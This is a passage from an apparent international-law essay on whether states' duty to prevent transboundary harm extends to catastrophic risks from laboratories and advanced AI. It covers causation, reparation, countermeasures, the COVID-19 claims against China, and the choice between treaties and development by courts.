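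Judges could therefore ask whether the assessment came before the approval, whether anyone independent reviewed it, and whether it gave a range or a single figure. They could also ask whether the state took obvious precautions, because the International Court of Justice expects states to use readily available technology against a risk. If a ministry never required cheap, regular testing of laboratory staff for infection, it was careless, regardless of whether the chance of a release was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. Johnson likewise thinks that courts can and must evaluate such risks by qualitative reasoning.

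The unknown probability also complicates the duty to notify other states, because the state of origin first judges whether the risk is significant. A ministry that adopts the figure of 1 in 10 million may conclude that it has nothing to report. The Court leaves the content of an assessment largely to each state, but it has required an objective test of whether a risk exists, so judges could reject an absurd conclusion. They would find it much harder to choose between two conclusions when competent scientists defend each of them.

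Procedural requirements also don't determine whether an experiment may go ahead after a proper assessment and consultations. A court would have to defer to the host government on that question unless the precautions were plainly inadequate. A careless government can therefore be found in breach of the duty, but the duty doesn't specify how much risk a careful government may impose on the rest of the world.

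### Foreseeing what has never happened

States do not answer for unforeseeable harm, and a catastrophe without precedent seems a clear example of it. The International Law Commission also took the view that harm which eventually happens does not prove there was a risk when the activity took place.

But the duty continues for as long as the activity does. The Commission's example is a safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous. New science can also reveal a weakness in a structure thought to be safe. On that reasoning, a government that licensed an AI developer in good faith has to reassess the risk once tests show that the developer's models break into other organisations' computers.

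It is unclear how specific the foresight must be. After the Bletchley Declaration, governments can hardly call the general danger of advanced AI unforeseeable, but they did not foresee any particular accident. If a court required foresight of the exact mechanism, no unprecedented disaster would count as foreseeable, but almost any disaster would if a single published warning were enough. The Commission's requirement that states keep identifying dangerous activities suggests a middle position in which a government that knows of the general danger must investigate further.

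It is also unclear whose foresight counts when experts disagree. The International Court of Justice could treat the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's reports as the best available science on climate, but no body has comparable standing on engineered pathogens or AI. Each side would bring its own properly informed observer, and this part of the objection will stand until governments accept a common scientific authority.

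### Proving the cause

Causation matters less than critics often assume, because a state can be responsible for a wrongful act whether or not the act causes harm, as the Court held in 2025. To obtain reparation, however, a claimant must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the injury. Some governments had argued that nobody could prove such a link for climate change, and others that judges should presume it, but the Court rejected both arguments.

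The Court did not treat the number of contributors as an obstacle to state responsibility. It reasoned that scientists can work out each state's share of total emissions, and that an injured state may proceed against one wrongdoer without suing the rest. It relied on its 2022 reparations judgment in *Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Uganda*, where it had accepted that judges may divide responsibility for an injury among several actors.

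AI has no equivalent of an emissions inventory. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an openly released American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the error may come from the original model, from the firm's changes to it, or from both. A claimant could still accuse either government of failing to regulate, but a court would have no measured shares by which to divide the damages.

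Pandemics raise a different difficulty because an outbreak from a laboratory has one source, which the claimant must identify and prove. Investigators still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. Inferences of the kind the Court allowed in Corfu Channel would help a claimant whose opponent controls the evidence, but in that case they had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. Other governments' failure to contain the virus would not by itself excuse the state of origin, because concurrent causes do not remove the obligation to make reparation.

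The hardest cases involve a government that failed to reduce a risk that would have existed anyway. Suppose careful supervision would have halved a laboratory's yearly chance of releasing a virus, from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100,000. If the government neglects that supervision and the virus escapes, there is an even chance that it would have escaped under proper supervision too. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, the Court found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the Srebrenica genocide but awarded no compensation for that failure, because it could not say with sufficient certainty that action by Serbia would have averted the killings. Judges who followed that reasoning would refuse compensation in most cases of ordinary negligence over a rare risk.

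They might depart from it, because the Court also said in 2025 that the causal link may vary with the rule broken and the nature of the injury. The law is not settled enough to rely on. Friškovec (2026), in *Heterogeneous Non-State Actors, Incoherent Causal Inquiries and Vague Obligations*, reports that several contributors to a symposium on state responsibility that autumn focused on how vague the role of causation remains. For compensation, this part of the objection largely succeeds.

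### Losses that no state could pay

A state that breaks its obligations owes full reparation, which must "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act". Even at only $100,000 per death, compensation for the 10 million deaths in the illustration would come to $1 trillion, more than the yearly output of all but about twenty countries. That total excludes compensation for illness and closed businesses.

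Where the extent of the damage is uncertain, courts may in exceptional cases award a global sum within the range that the evidence supports. In 2022 the Court ordered Uganda to pay the Congo $325 million on this basis, after satisfying itself that Uganda could afford the amount. The Congo had claimed more than $11 billion. A global sum addresses uncertainty about how much a state owes, but it does not help victims when the state cannot pay.

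A limit on what a state can pay also weakens its incentive to take care. If the laboratory's government could afford compensation for at most 100,000 deaths, it would expect to pay for an average of one death a year. The plant's government would expect to pay for ten, even though the laboratory's expected death toll is ten times the plant's. A government choosing between the two on financial grounds alone would spend its money on making the plant safer.

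Compensation is meaningless if a catastrophe leaves nobody alive to claim it, so the only useful obligations are those that apply before any harm occurs. The law of state responsibility contains some of these. A state in continuing breach must stop and may have to guarantee that it will not repeat the breach. The International Court of Justice has confirmed that both consequences apply even if no harm has occurred.

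### Borrowing from nuclear and vaccine schemes

Governments could arrange in advance for compensation by making someone liable without proof of fault. The International Law Commission's non-binding *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) recommend this for hazardous activities generally, along with compulsory insurance, industry funds, and public money if those run out.

Tran examines what a compensation scheme for AI could take from existing ones. International vaccine programmes paid people injured by COVID-19 vaccines regardless of fault. The nuclear conventions channel all claims to the reactor's operator, who is strictly liable, and provide further layers of funding beyond the operator's own. Under the Paris Convention and its supplement, at least €700 million comes from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states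 together. Claims for property damage generally expire after ten years, and claims for personal injury expire after thirty under the revised rules.

Tran finds obstacles to copying any of this:

- Insurers need odds, and nobody can state the probability or the severity of the worst AI accidents.
- Negotiators would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident.
- A reactor has one operator, whereas an AI product may have a developer, several adapters and a small firm that sells it. Liability channelled to the small firm would ruin the firm and leave victims unpaid.
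- A fund large enough to matter would need public money, so taxpayers would cover the losses of companies that keep the profits.
- Poorer countries might be unable to meet the minimum cover, and rivalry between the United States and China makes any common fund unlikely.

The third obstacle seems easier to overcome than Tran suggests, at least for catastrophic harm, because few companies train the most capable models and a treaty could channel liability to them. The amount of compensation is a much harder problem. The three layers of nuclear compensation total €1.5 billion, or €150 for each death in the illustration. A scheme of that size could compensate the victims of a serious accident but would be far too small for a catastrophe.

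None of this defeats the duty of prevention, which does not depend on a compensation fund. But it removes one argument for the extension, which is that it would make states pay for the disasters they cause. Tran also thinks that prevention alone is not enough, because some AI failures appear only once people use the systems. That is a good reason to want insurance for ordinary AI accidents. But where the harm would be more than anyone could pay for, states have to rely on prevention, whether or not it is reliable.

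### Looking back and looking forward

How much of the doctrine still applies at this scale depends on whether the rule of prevention mainly concerns harm that has already happened or harm that might happen. The proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight is a useful test because nobody has yet deployed the technology on a large scale. In its best-known version, aircraft would keep spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere, possibly for centuries. The spraying could disrupt monsoons and damage the ozone layer, and if it stopped suddenly, temperatures would rise quickly.

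Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, interprets the customary duty as both obliging a state to reduce and compensate for harm already done and binding it before any harm occurs. She describes three conclusions lawyers might draw about the technology: a ban on deployment until transboundary harm can be ruled out; permission on conditions such as impact assessment, openness and caution; or permission if the state takes reasonable steps to deal with side-effects. She considers the last too weak and finds strong arguments for treating deployment as unlawful.

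Sulyok concedes that no judgment has yet found a breach of the forward-looking duty without material harm. That is true of the substantive duty, but in the San Juan River road case the Court had already found a breach of the duty to assess without proof of significant harm. Two months after her article appeared, the 2025 opinion confirmed that a breach does not require harm. The forward-looking reading is now the much better account of the environmental duty and the only one useful against a catastrophe.

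Her argument for a ban is harder to apply to laboratories and AI. Spraying particles changes the weather on purpose, and some harm abroad is foreseeable even when the technology works as planned. A laboratory or an AI system would cause a catastrophe only if something went badly wrong. Inaction also harms people, because warming continues without spraying and diseases go without vaccines if laboratories can't do the research. A rule against every activity that might cause harm abroad would close both the illustrative plant and the laboratory, whereas the Prevention Articles let a state run both if it exercises due diligence.

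## Enforcement, countermeasures and blame

A state that fails to exercise due diligence over a laboratory or an AI developer commits a wrongful act. The injured state can ask for reparation, and it can also take countermeasures by suspending some of its own obligations towards the wrongdoer until the wrongdoer complies. Critics object that recognising this duty would give governments new legal grounds for retaliation in fields where they already distrust each other.

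### From breach to countermeasure

A state takes a countermeasure when, for example, it freezes another state's assets or refuses landing rights that a treaty guarantees. Retorsion, such as ending voluntary aid, is also unfriendly but breaks no obligation, so a state may resort to it whenever it likes. A state may take countermeasures only in response to a breach.

The International Law Commission set out the conditions in *Countermeasures*, a chapter of its 2001 articles on state responsibility:

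- The injured state must first demand that the other state comply, and must offer to negotiate.
- It may act only against the responsible state, and only to make that state stop the breach or repair the damage. It may not punish.
- Its measures must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.
- They must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights in question.
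- They may not involve force, violate fundamental human rights or infringe the inviolability of diplomats.
- The injured state must suspend them once the breach has ceased and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides.

A countermeasure need not concern the same subject as the breach. A government with a complaint about a laboratory could suspend an aviation agreement, although it could show proportionality more easily if the countermeasure and the breach were related.

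No authority has to approve a countermeasure in advance. Each state judges "at its own risk" whether the other has broken the law, and if it is mistaken, its countermeasure is itself a wrongful act. Tribunals have sometimes enforced the limits on countermeasures. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube was disproportionate, even though Hungary had broken a treaty first. In 2008 an investment tribunal rejected Mexico's defence that a tax was a countermeasure against the United States, partly because the tribunal had no power to decide whether the United States had broken the law first.

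Proportionality is a loose test, however. A 1978 arbitration over air routes followed a dispute in which France stopped an American airline from switching to a different size of aircraft in London, and the United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The American measure was more costly, but the arbitrators accepted it because they also considered the importance of the principle at stake. They admitted that their assessment was very approximate.

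Proportionality is even harder to judge before anybody has been hurt. A government can breach the duty just by failing to assess a risk, so another state may claim a right to countermeasures at that stage. It is also unclear which state counts as injured when the risk falls on every country equally. The Commission called countermeasures by states that are not injured "controversial" and left the question open. Allinson (2026), in *State Responsibility in Crisis*, points out that the rules on responsibility grew out of disputes in which one state had injured another, and that few of today's main problems fit that pattern.

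### Jensen and Watts on cyber due diligence

The fullest version of the objection concerns hacking. *A Cyber Duty of Due Diligence* (Jensen and Watts, 2017) begins with an advantage of the duty. A victim of hacking can seldom prove who attacked it, and without that proof it may not take countermeasures against anybody. In the paper's example, one state uses servers in a second state to incite violence in a third, and the victim can trace the messages only as far as the servers. If the victim warns the host state and the host does nothing, the host has broken its own duty of diligence, and the victim may take countermeasures against the host.

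Jensen and Watts think that this solution could make relations between states less stable. A more precise duty may simply put more states in breach, especially if it requires them to monitor their networks, which many developing countries cannot do. More breaches would mean more occasions for lawful retaliation, and it is easy to imagine two governments trading countermeasures. They add three further costs:

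- Officials who grow used to breaking obligations for a good reason may come to respect those obligations less.
- States that become skilled at self-help may lose interest in tribunals and shared response teams.
- The hacker escapes, and can move to servers in the next careless country.

They present this as a warning about aggressive use of the duty, and concede that nobody knows how much countermeasures weaken respect for law.

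Every new obligation creates new ways to break it, so their main argument would count against almost any rule of international law. The argument has more force here because due diligence is vague and weak states would often fail to meet it. The record since 2017 gives the prediction little support. Many governments now accept a duty of cyber due diligence, but none is known to have publicly cited another state's failure to exercise it to justify a countermeasure. The lack of known cases is only modest evidence against the prediction, because governments tend to keep their cyber operations secret.

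The four drawbacks apply unevenly to other technologies. A frontier AI developer has a known location and a government able to regulate it, so retaliation would seldom hit the wrong country. Retaliation for an outbreak, as for hacking, would be more likely to do so. Countermeasures against a poor country with weak disease surveillance would make it poorer without making it better at detecting the next virus.

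### Two rivals and an AI project

Suppose two rival powers, A and B, are both developing advanced AI. During a test, a model belonging to a company in A breaks into computers in B. The company then starts training a much stronger model. B says that A has let the company skip essential safety tests, and demands that A stop the training. A replies that its regulator approved the plan, that B's own companies are no more careful, and that B only wants time to catch up.

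| What B might do | How the law would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| Stop selling computer chips to A, if no treaty forbids this | Retorsion, lawful whether or not A is in breach |
| Suspend an aviation treaty with A | A countermeasure, lawful only if A is in breach and B meets the other conditions |
| Enter the company's network and pause the training, leaving everything intact | Perhaps a countermeasure, under the same conditions |
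| Delete the model for good | Hard to defend, because B cannot reverse it |
| Disable the cooling so that the machines burn out | Probably a use of force, and so unlawful |
| Bomb the data centre | A use of force, and unlawful |

The duty matters for the second and third rows, where B's conduct is unlawful unless A has broken an obligation. It makes no difference to the first row, because B may stop selling chips even if A has broken no obligation, or to the last, because a breach of a duty of care would not entitle B to drop bombs.

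The danger is that both governments may sincerely believe they are in the right. Nobody has settled how much testing is reasonable for an AI model, so A can believe it took due care. A will then regard B's intrusion as wrongful and answer with its own countermeasures, which B will regard as a second breach. Covert operations add to the risk because A may not be able to tell whether an intruder means to pause a training run or prepare an attack.

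Proportionality might not restrain B much. B has suffered only a minor intrusion so far, which would justify only a mild response. But B can argue that the rights in question include the survival of its population, and the air routes arbitration allows B to count more than its losses so far. The Commission's articles also let a state take urgent countermeasures to preserve its rights without first giving notice or offering to negotiate. A government that sincerely fears a catastrophe would probably rely on both arguments.

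The ban on force is much firmer. Under the UN Charter, a state may use force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation, and carelessness is not an armed attack. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, saying that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. Threatening force can also be unlawful. In 2007 a tribunal held that Suriname had threatened force when its navy ordered an oil rig out of disputed waters, and it rejected Suriname's argument that this was a countermeasure against Guyana. It is less clear when a cyber operation counts as force, although many governments would say it does if its effects were comparable to those of a physical attack.

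An aggressor might still use the other side's breach of the duty to win sympathy for a strike. But governments that want to bomb a reactor or a data centre have usually cited self-defence, which they could do whether or not the duty existed.

### COVID-19 and the missing court

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many politicians and some lawyers called for China to pay, among them Miller, whose argument rested on transboundary harm. No government took China to an international court, although the losses were large and the idea had public support in the United States. Guidi and Maisley (2021), in *Who Should Pay for COVID-19?*, cite an estimate of $8.1 trillion to $15.8 trillion for the pandemic's total cost, and an April 2020 poll in which 54 per cent of Americans wanted China to pay.

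One reason is that international courts can hear a case against a state only if it has consented. China has never made the declaration that would give the International Court of Justice general jurisdiction over its disputes, and the International Health Regulations do not require their parties to accept a court's jurisdiction. Lawyers looked for consent in other treaties. One suggested the WHO's constitution, but according to David Fidler the only concrete duties it places on members are to pay their contributions and submit certain reports. Others suggested the convention on civil aviation, which is even less relevant. The court could have given an advisory opinion without China's consent, but that opinion would not have bound China.

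Claimants fared little better in national courts, where foreign states are generally immune. Missouri sued China in an American federal court in April 2020. An appeals court dismissed most of the case but allowed a claim that China had hoarded protective equipment, because that was commercial activity. In March 2025, after China declined to appear, a judge awarded Missouri about $24 billion on that claim. The award is based on American law and does not enforce the duty to prevent transboundary harm.

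AI disputes would face the same obstacle. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, so neither of the two leading AI powers could bring the other before the Court without its consent. This strengthens the objection about countermeasures, because the rule that a state takes countermeasures at its own risk deters very little if no court is likely to rule on them.

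The lawyers John Yoo and Robert Delahunty, whom Guidi and Maisley discuss, proposed self-help. They distrusted China's attitude to courts and urged other countries to use their sovereign powers "to secure compensation and deter future wrongdoing". A state may take countermeasures to obtain compensation that another state owes it, but not to deter future breaches. A state taking countermeasures against China would also have had to show that China owed it compensation, which nobody had established.

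Retaliation did follow, though not over a legal claim. In April 2020 Australia called for an inquiry into the origin of the virus. The next month China imposed tariffs of about 80 per cent on Australian barley. China said that Australian growers were selling below cost, but many Australians saw the tariffs as punishment for the request. Australia had not accused China of breaching the no-harm rule, so the quarrel shows that blame can damage relations even when no state invokes the rule.

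### Lawsuits and rivalry

Guidi and Maisley object to treating the COVID-19 pandemic as a lawsuit. Under the "lawsuit approach", states may do as they please but must pay for any harm they cause. They argue that facts alone cannot settle who is liable, because "harm" and "cause" have no fixed meaning until people agree on what states owe one another. After a house fire, for example, people blame whoever left the stove on, although the fire also needed oxygen. Similarly, aeroplanes spread COVID-19 around the world, but hardly anybody blames the airlines, because governments consider air travel worth the risk.

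National courts fill such gaps by asking what a reasonable person would have done, and they draw the answer from the customs of a community. Guidi and Maisley find no world community with settled customs of that kind. A court that judged China's regulation of wildlife markets would have to decide how much one country should spend to protect others, which is a question about how to distribute costs fairly. If poor countries must change how they farm to protect American lives, they can ask why American taxpayers should not make similar sacrifices for them.

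This is a good argument against simple claims for compensation, but it is less damaging to prevention. Under Article 10 of the Prevention Articles, states already consider how far the states at risk are willing to contribute to the cost of precautions, so the law allows some of the bargaining that Guidi and Maisley want. A court can also find a ministry careless for licensing a high-containment laboratory and never inspecting it, without needing a theory of global justice. Wildlife markets and deforestation are much harder cases, because many people depend on them and no government has agreed how much risk they justify.

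Knox and Tzouvala (2021), in *International Law of State Responsibility and COVID-19*, ask what purpose the debate served, given that the claims had almost no prospect of success. They place it within the rivalry between China and the United States and its allies, and observe that responsibility is "always laid at the feet of one's opponents". They also argue that the focus on states hid how worldwide production and trade contribute to the emergence and spread of disease. Quintana and Uriburu (2020), in *Modest International Law*, make a related criticism of their own profession, arguing that its debate on responsibility concealed how international law had helped create the conditions for the pandemic.

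The 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic seems to support the point about rivalry. Health authorities first detected the virus in the United States, yet nobody seriously proposed suing over it. Guidi and Maisley suggest a simpler reason: effective drugs were soon available and the confirmed death toll was only about 18,500. Both explanations could be true.

A selective accusation can still be correct, so the motives of China's accusers do not show whether China broke a rule. But if governments invoke the duty only against their rivals, other states will come to regard it as a weapon, and the rivals will have little reason to accept it as law. The point about production is only partly fair, since the duty does require governments to regulate private farms and laboratories. However, it requires each government to do so only within its own country, and it places no obligation on the countries whose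 consumers create the demand.

### Whether the duty would restrain or inflame

Proponents reply that the conditions on countermeasures restrain states. A government that fears a rival's AI project may retaliate either way, but only if the duty exists does it legally have to state its complaint, offer to talk, and choose a response that it can undo. These conditions help between governments that care about appearing lawful, but they protect weak states much less. The Commission acknowledged that countermeasures are open to abuse and that inequality between states makes the abuse worse, since a small country can hardly pressure a large one by suspending a treaty.

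A related reply is that governments will accuse each other anyway, and a legal standard may discipline them. Guidi and Maisley take up the idea that hypocrisy has a "civilizing force", because once a government has appealed to a rule, even insincerely, its audience can hold it to that rule. A critic of suing China made much the same point as a warning, asking Americans to imagine other countries making them pay for Washington's mistakes. The evidence from 2020 is mixed. Lawyers who examined the claims had to ask what China knew by mid-December 2019 and when it told the WHO. Those are better questions than who "unleashed" a plague, President Trump's word at the United Nations, but there is little sign that the law made politicians more careful.

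The best reply is that the duty mostly influences states before any dispute arises. A ministry that believes it must license laboratories and assess their risks may do so even if nobody threatens it. Katja Creutz, a Finnish scholar whom Guidi and Maisley cite, expected legal claims against China to fail but hoped the accusations would push it to improve its response to infectious diseases.

Blame may also discourage governments from warning others. Under the health regulations in force before 2005, governments often failed to report outbreaks because they feared losing trade and tourism when other countries reacted. A possible claim for damages gives them another reason to stay silent. Silence also breaches the duty to warn, but the losses from reporting come at once, while a court may never hear the case.

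The objection from escalation is therefore sound but limited. It does not show that states lack the duty, and it concerns measures between a trade embargo and an armed attack. Within that range, the objection is serious for AI, because the standard of care is unsettled and no court has jurisdiction over the main rivals. States could reduce the danger of escalation without giving up the duty, because the Commission's rules on countermeasures apply only where governments have not agreed otherwise. World Trade Organization members, for example, must obtain authorisation before they suspend trade concessions in a dispute. A treaty on pathogens or AI could include a similar requirement, but if the duty rests on custom alone, each injured state judges for itself whether countermeasures are justified.

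## New treaties or development by courts

Critics of the extension think that governments should negotiate rules for catastrophic technologies and that judges and scholars should stop looking for them in old cases about smoke and mines. They give four reasons. States should consent to whatever binds them. A treaty can contain limits, inspections and funding that no court could derive from the words "reasonable care". Governments may turn against a court that goes further than they have agreed. And diplomats have less reason to negotiate if lawyers tell them the duty already exists.

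### Consent

A treaty binds a state because its government agreed to it, usually with its parliament's approval. In the United States, two thirds of the Senate must consent. Parliaments don't vote on customary law, and the fifteen judges of the International Court of Justice can announce a customary rule that many governments have never discussed, as they did with the environmental duty in 1996.

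The General Assembly can also ask the Court for an advisory opinion against the wishes of the states most affected. It requested the nuclear weapons opinion in December 1994 by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, and fewer than half of the UN's members voted in favour. By contrast, the Assembly adopted the request for the climate opinion in March 2023 without a vote.

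Proponents rightly reply that customary law has never required each state's signature, and that newly independent countries are bound by existing rules without being asked. But this only supports applying rules that already exist. If states have accepted a general duty to prevent serious harm, a court can apply it to a virus without fresh consent. Otherwise, the court is making law. The argument from consent therefore depends mostly on the evidence of state practice, though it also gives judges a reason to ask for better evidence when a rule would affect a country's defence or its largest industry.

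### The Prevention Articles since 2001

The International Law Commission drafted the Prevention Articles in the form of a framework convention, according to Pemmaraju, and recommended that the General Assembly turn them into one. In 2007 the Assembly attached the articles to a resolution and commended them to governments. The Assembly returned to the subject in 2010, 2013, 2016 and 2019 without deciding on a convention.

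The UN General Assembly adopted its latest resolution on the subject, *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022), on 7 December. The resolution "commends once again" the articles, invites governments to comment on a possible convention, and puts the subject on the agenda of the session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly's legal committee, the Sixth Committee, had approved the draft without a vote a month earlier.

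The United Nations' *Sixth Committee Speakers Remain Undecided about Best Use of Draft Texts* summarises the debate that October. Egypt, Mexico and Sierra Leone wanted a binding treaty, and Sierra Leone's delegate repeated the old description of the committee as a graveyard for the Commission's work. Türkiye, the United States and New Zealand, which also spoke for Australia and Canada, wanted to leave the text as it was. In *U.S. Remarks at a Meeting of the Sixth Committee*, Bigge (2022) gave the American view that the articles are "non-binding standards" and that the Commission had not designed them as the basis of a global treaty. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own recommendation, which Portugal's delegate recalled in the same debate.

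Critics can fairly say that states have had a quarter of a century to bind themselves to these procedures for ordinary factories and dams, and have declined. An advocate who presents the whole text as law has no good answer to this. But not all governments that oppose a convention reject the duty. New Zealand's delegate argued that courts already refer to the articles and that there was "little to be gained" from a treaty. On the other side, Egypt called the obligation not to cause significant harm an established customary rule. Micronesia described a duty to protect other countries' people, property and environment, and said states must keep regulating such harm whether or not a convention exists.

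Cameroon asked for the definition of transboundary harm to include chemical, biological and radiological harm. Proponents of the extension could cite this as support, though it also suggests that Cameroon's delegate did not think the present text clearly covered such harm. Egypt wanted a clearer definition of "physical consequences", a phrase that is hard to apply to AI.

There is also a respectable reason not to turn the International Law Commission's articles on prevention into a treaty. The American lawyer David Caron argued in 2002, about the Commission's articles on state responsibility, that a text may carry more authority as the Commission's work than as a treaty few states join. The UN convention on international rivers, which grew out of another Commission draft, was adopted in 1997 but did not enter into force until 2014, and most states have never joined it. If only thirty or forty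 states joined a prevention convention, every other government could argue that it had not accepted the duty.

Pemmaraju thinks judges have confirmed the main parts of the articles as customary law, and that their standard of care could gradually extend to cyberattacks. Even he would use a different legal basis for risks that have no physical consequences and no traceable source.

### Limits, inspectors and money

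The critics have a stronger argument about what a treaty can contain, because it can include rules that nobody could deduce from a duty to take reasonable care. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of listed ozone-depleting chemicals by fixed percentages on fixed dates. In 1990 they added a fund to help poorer countries comply. A two-thirds majority can tighten the schedule for chemicals already on the list, and the change then binds every party.

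In Trail Smelter, the doctrine's founding case, the tribunal wrote detailed operating rules for the plant. The United States and Canada had asked it to do so in a 1935 convention and had agreed beforehand to accept the result. Because the rules rested partly on a treaty, the case does not show that courts could write such rules without one.

Courts have no permanent inspectors and no budget for precautions. In its 2011 opinion on mining, the seabed chamber of the Law of the Sea Tribunal held that a sponsoring state that has taken proper care does not have to pay for damage its contractor causes. If the contractor cannot pay, the victims get nothing. Given these limits, the chamber could only suggest, as Pemmaraju recounts, that a trust fund might cover the loss.

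Governments can write strict terms into a treaty, but they may choose not to. They left inspectors out of the Biological Weapons Convention and penalties out of the Convention on Nuclear Safety. A negotiated treaty can therefore set a lower standard than reasonable care.

Fixed limits also become outdated. If an AI treaty capped the computation used to train a model, developers might learn to build an equally dangerous model below the cap, and the parties would have to agree on a new one. A duty of due diligence requires governments to keep up with the science without an amendment. The Montreal Protocol shows that negotiators can solve this problem, but only if states are willing to let a majority change their obligations, which the leading AI powers would find difficult.

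### Treaty timetables

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Government experts met in Vienna that summer and drafted two conventions in about four weeks, and states adopted both on 26 September. One convention covers early notification. The other, on assistance, allows a country facing a nuclear emergency to ask other parties or the International Atomic Energy Agency for help, and each party decides what it can offer. No government brought a legal claim against the Soviet Union.

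The response to Chernobyl, the worst transboundary nuclear accident, is the best precedent for the critics, because the useful law came from diplomats rather than judges. The two treaties adopted in 1986, on early notification and emergency assistance, were possible partly because the experts could start from guidelines the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in 1984 and 1985. The treaties also required little of governments, since neither changed how anyone built or ran a reactor. States did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994, and its obligations are mild.

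The treaties then helped to shape more general principles. Pemmaraju links them to Principle 19 of the Rio Declaration, which calls on states to give prior notice of activities that may cause significant environmental harm across a border. But states agreed on the nuclear rules only after the accident, and the first accident with an engineered pathogen might do too much harm for states to wait and learn from it.

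The Pandemic Agreement has been slower, although governments began it in the middle of a pandemic. They decided to negotiate in December 2021 and aimed to finish by May 2024. WHO members adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025 without its annex on pathogen samples, and they also missed their May 2026 deadline for the annex. In early November 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reported that France's global health ambassador, Anne-Claire Amprou, was joining the leadership of the talks. The new target is the Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). States cannot sign before then, so even if all goes well, the agreement will enter into force more than seven years after the first cases of COVID-19.

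Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human control, have taken longer still. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing rules and to finish by 2028, but left open whether the rules will be binding. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The talks take place under a weapons convention whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a text, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. Brazil was one of seven countries that had proposed formal negotiations, and its ambassador said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

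The states that want a ban could negotiate one elsewhere. Canada did this in 1996, when talks under the same convention produced only weak limits on landmines. Fourteen months later, willing states signed a treaty banning the mines. The United States, Russia and China have never joined it. An AI treaty without the United States and China would not cover most of the companies that worry people.

The deadlock in Geneva does little to strengthen the case for development by courts. A court asked whether custom already bans autonomous weapons would find governments as divided as the International Court of Justice found them over nuclear weapons in 1996. Courts are not especially quick either. The climate opinion came 28 months after the Assembly asked for it, which is fast compared with most treaties, but the judges could not start until they were asked. The Court did not rule on the prevention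 of cross-border pollution in any detail until Pulp Mills in 2010, almost seventy years after the second Trail Smelter award.

### States that stay out

Customary law applies while states are still negotiating a treaty, and it also applies to states that refuse to join the treaty or later leave it. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. France and China did not join, and both conducted atmospheric tests after that. When Australia and New Zealand sued France ten years later, they could not rely on the treaty because France had never accepted it.

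States also leave treaties. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, but under the Court's 2025 reasoning it still owes other states a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, fearing Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty. A government under that kind of pressure can leave a treaty in months, but it has no equivalent procedure for leaving customary law.

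This is the proponents' best reply, and its value depends entirely on how much customary law exists. A state that had joined none of the treaties would still have a well-established duty regarding reactor fallout. Its duty regarding laboratory accidents is arguable, and the case for one regarding software is weaker still.

Negotiations can help create the missing custom. Between 1973 and 1982, governments drafting the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea settled on a 200-mile exclusive economic zone, and many claimed one without waiting for the treaty. Those claims turned a new idea into a general rule, which the Court accepted as custom in 1985, nine years before the convention entered into force. Negotiations can also work against a proposed rule, as they did when negotiators removed the no-harm language from the draft Pandemic Agreement.

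### Backlash

Governments sometimes respond to unwelcome cases by limiting a court's jurisdiction over them. In 1973, while considering cases brought by Australia and New Zealand, the International Court of Justice asked France to avoid nuclear tests that dropped fallout on the two countries. France ignored the order, and in January 1974 it withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, which it has never restored. In 2012 Colombia left a regional treaty on settling disputes, days after losing waters to Nicaragua in a maritime case. The Court dismissed the Marshall Islands' case against Britain over nuclear disarmament in 2016 for lack of a dispute, but the next year Britain still excluded most future cases about nuclear weapons from its acceptance of jurisdiction.

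Two of these three cases concerned nuclear weapons, so critics have reason to expect trouble when judges deal with technologies that governments consider vital. But all three governments were protecting themselves from lawsuits, and none went on to deny the underlying rules. France, for example, stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere and now accepts a duty of due diligence in cyberspace.

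The reaction to the climate opinion has been friendlier. In 2026 the United Nations General Assembly called on all states to comply with their climate obligations "as identified by the Court" and asked the Secretary-General to report on ways to improve compliance. An advisory opinion can in this way let diplomats argue about how to carry out obligations instead of whether they exist.

AI would be a harder case than climate. Most states would gain from an opinion that obliged the United States and China to supervise their developers, so a majority in the Assembly might well welcome it, but the two countries that mattered could both dismiss it. On climate, the judges applied a duty they had recognised almost thirty years earlier. If they announced a new duty for AI based on little state practice, and both leading powers publicly rejected it, those rejections would become evidence against a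 customary rule. An advocate might do better to let practice build up before seeking an opinion.

### Whether an existing duty discourages negotiation

As the critics argue, governments do seem less keen to negotiate a new rule when they believe they already have one. New Zealand's speech in 2022 is direct evidence of this, since its delegate opposed a convention partly on the grounds that the existing articles were working well. In the UN's talks on cyberspace, too, the governments that thought existing law was sufficient resisted a new treaty.

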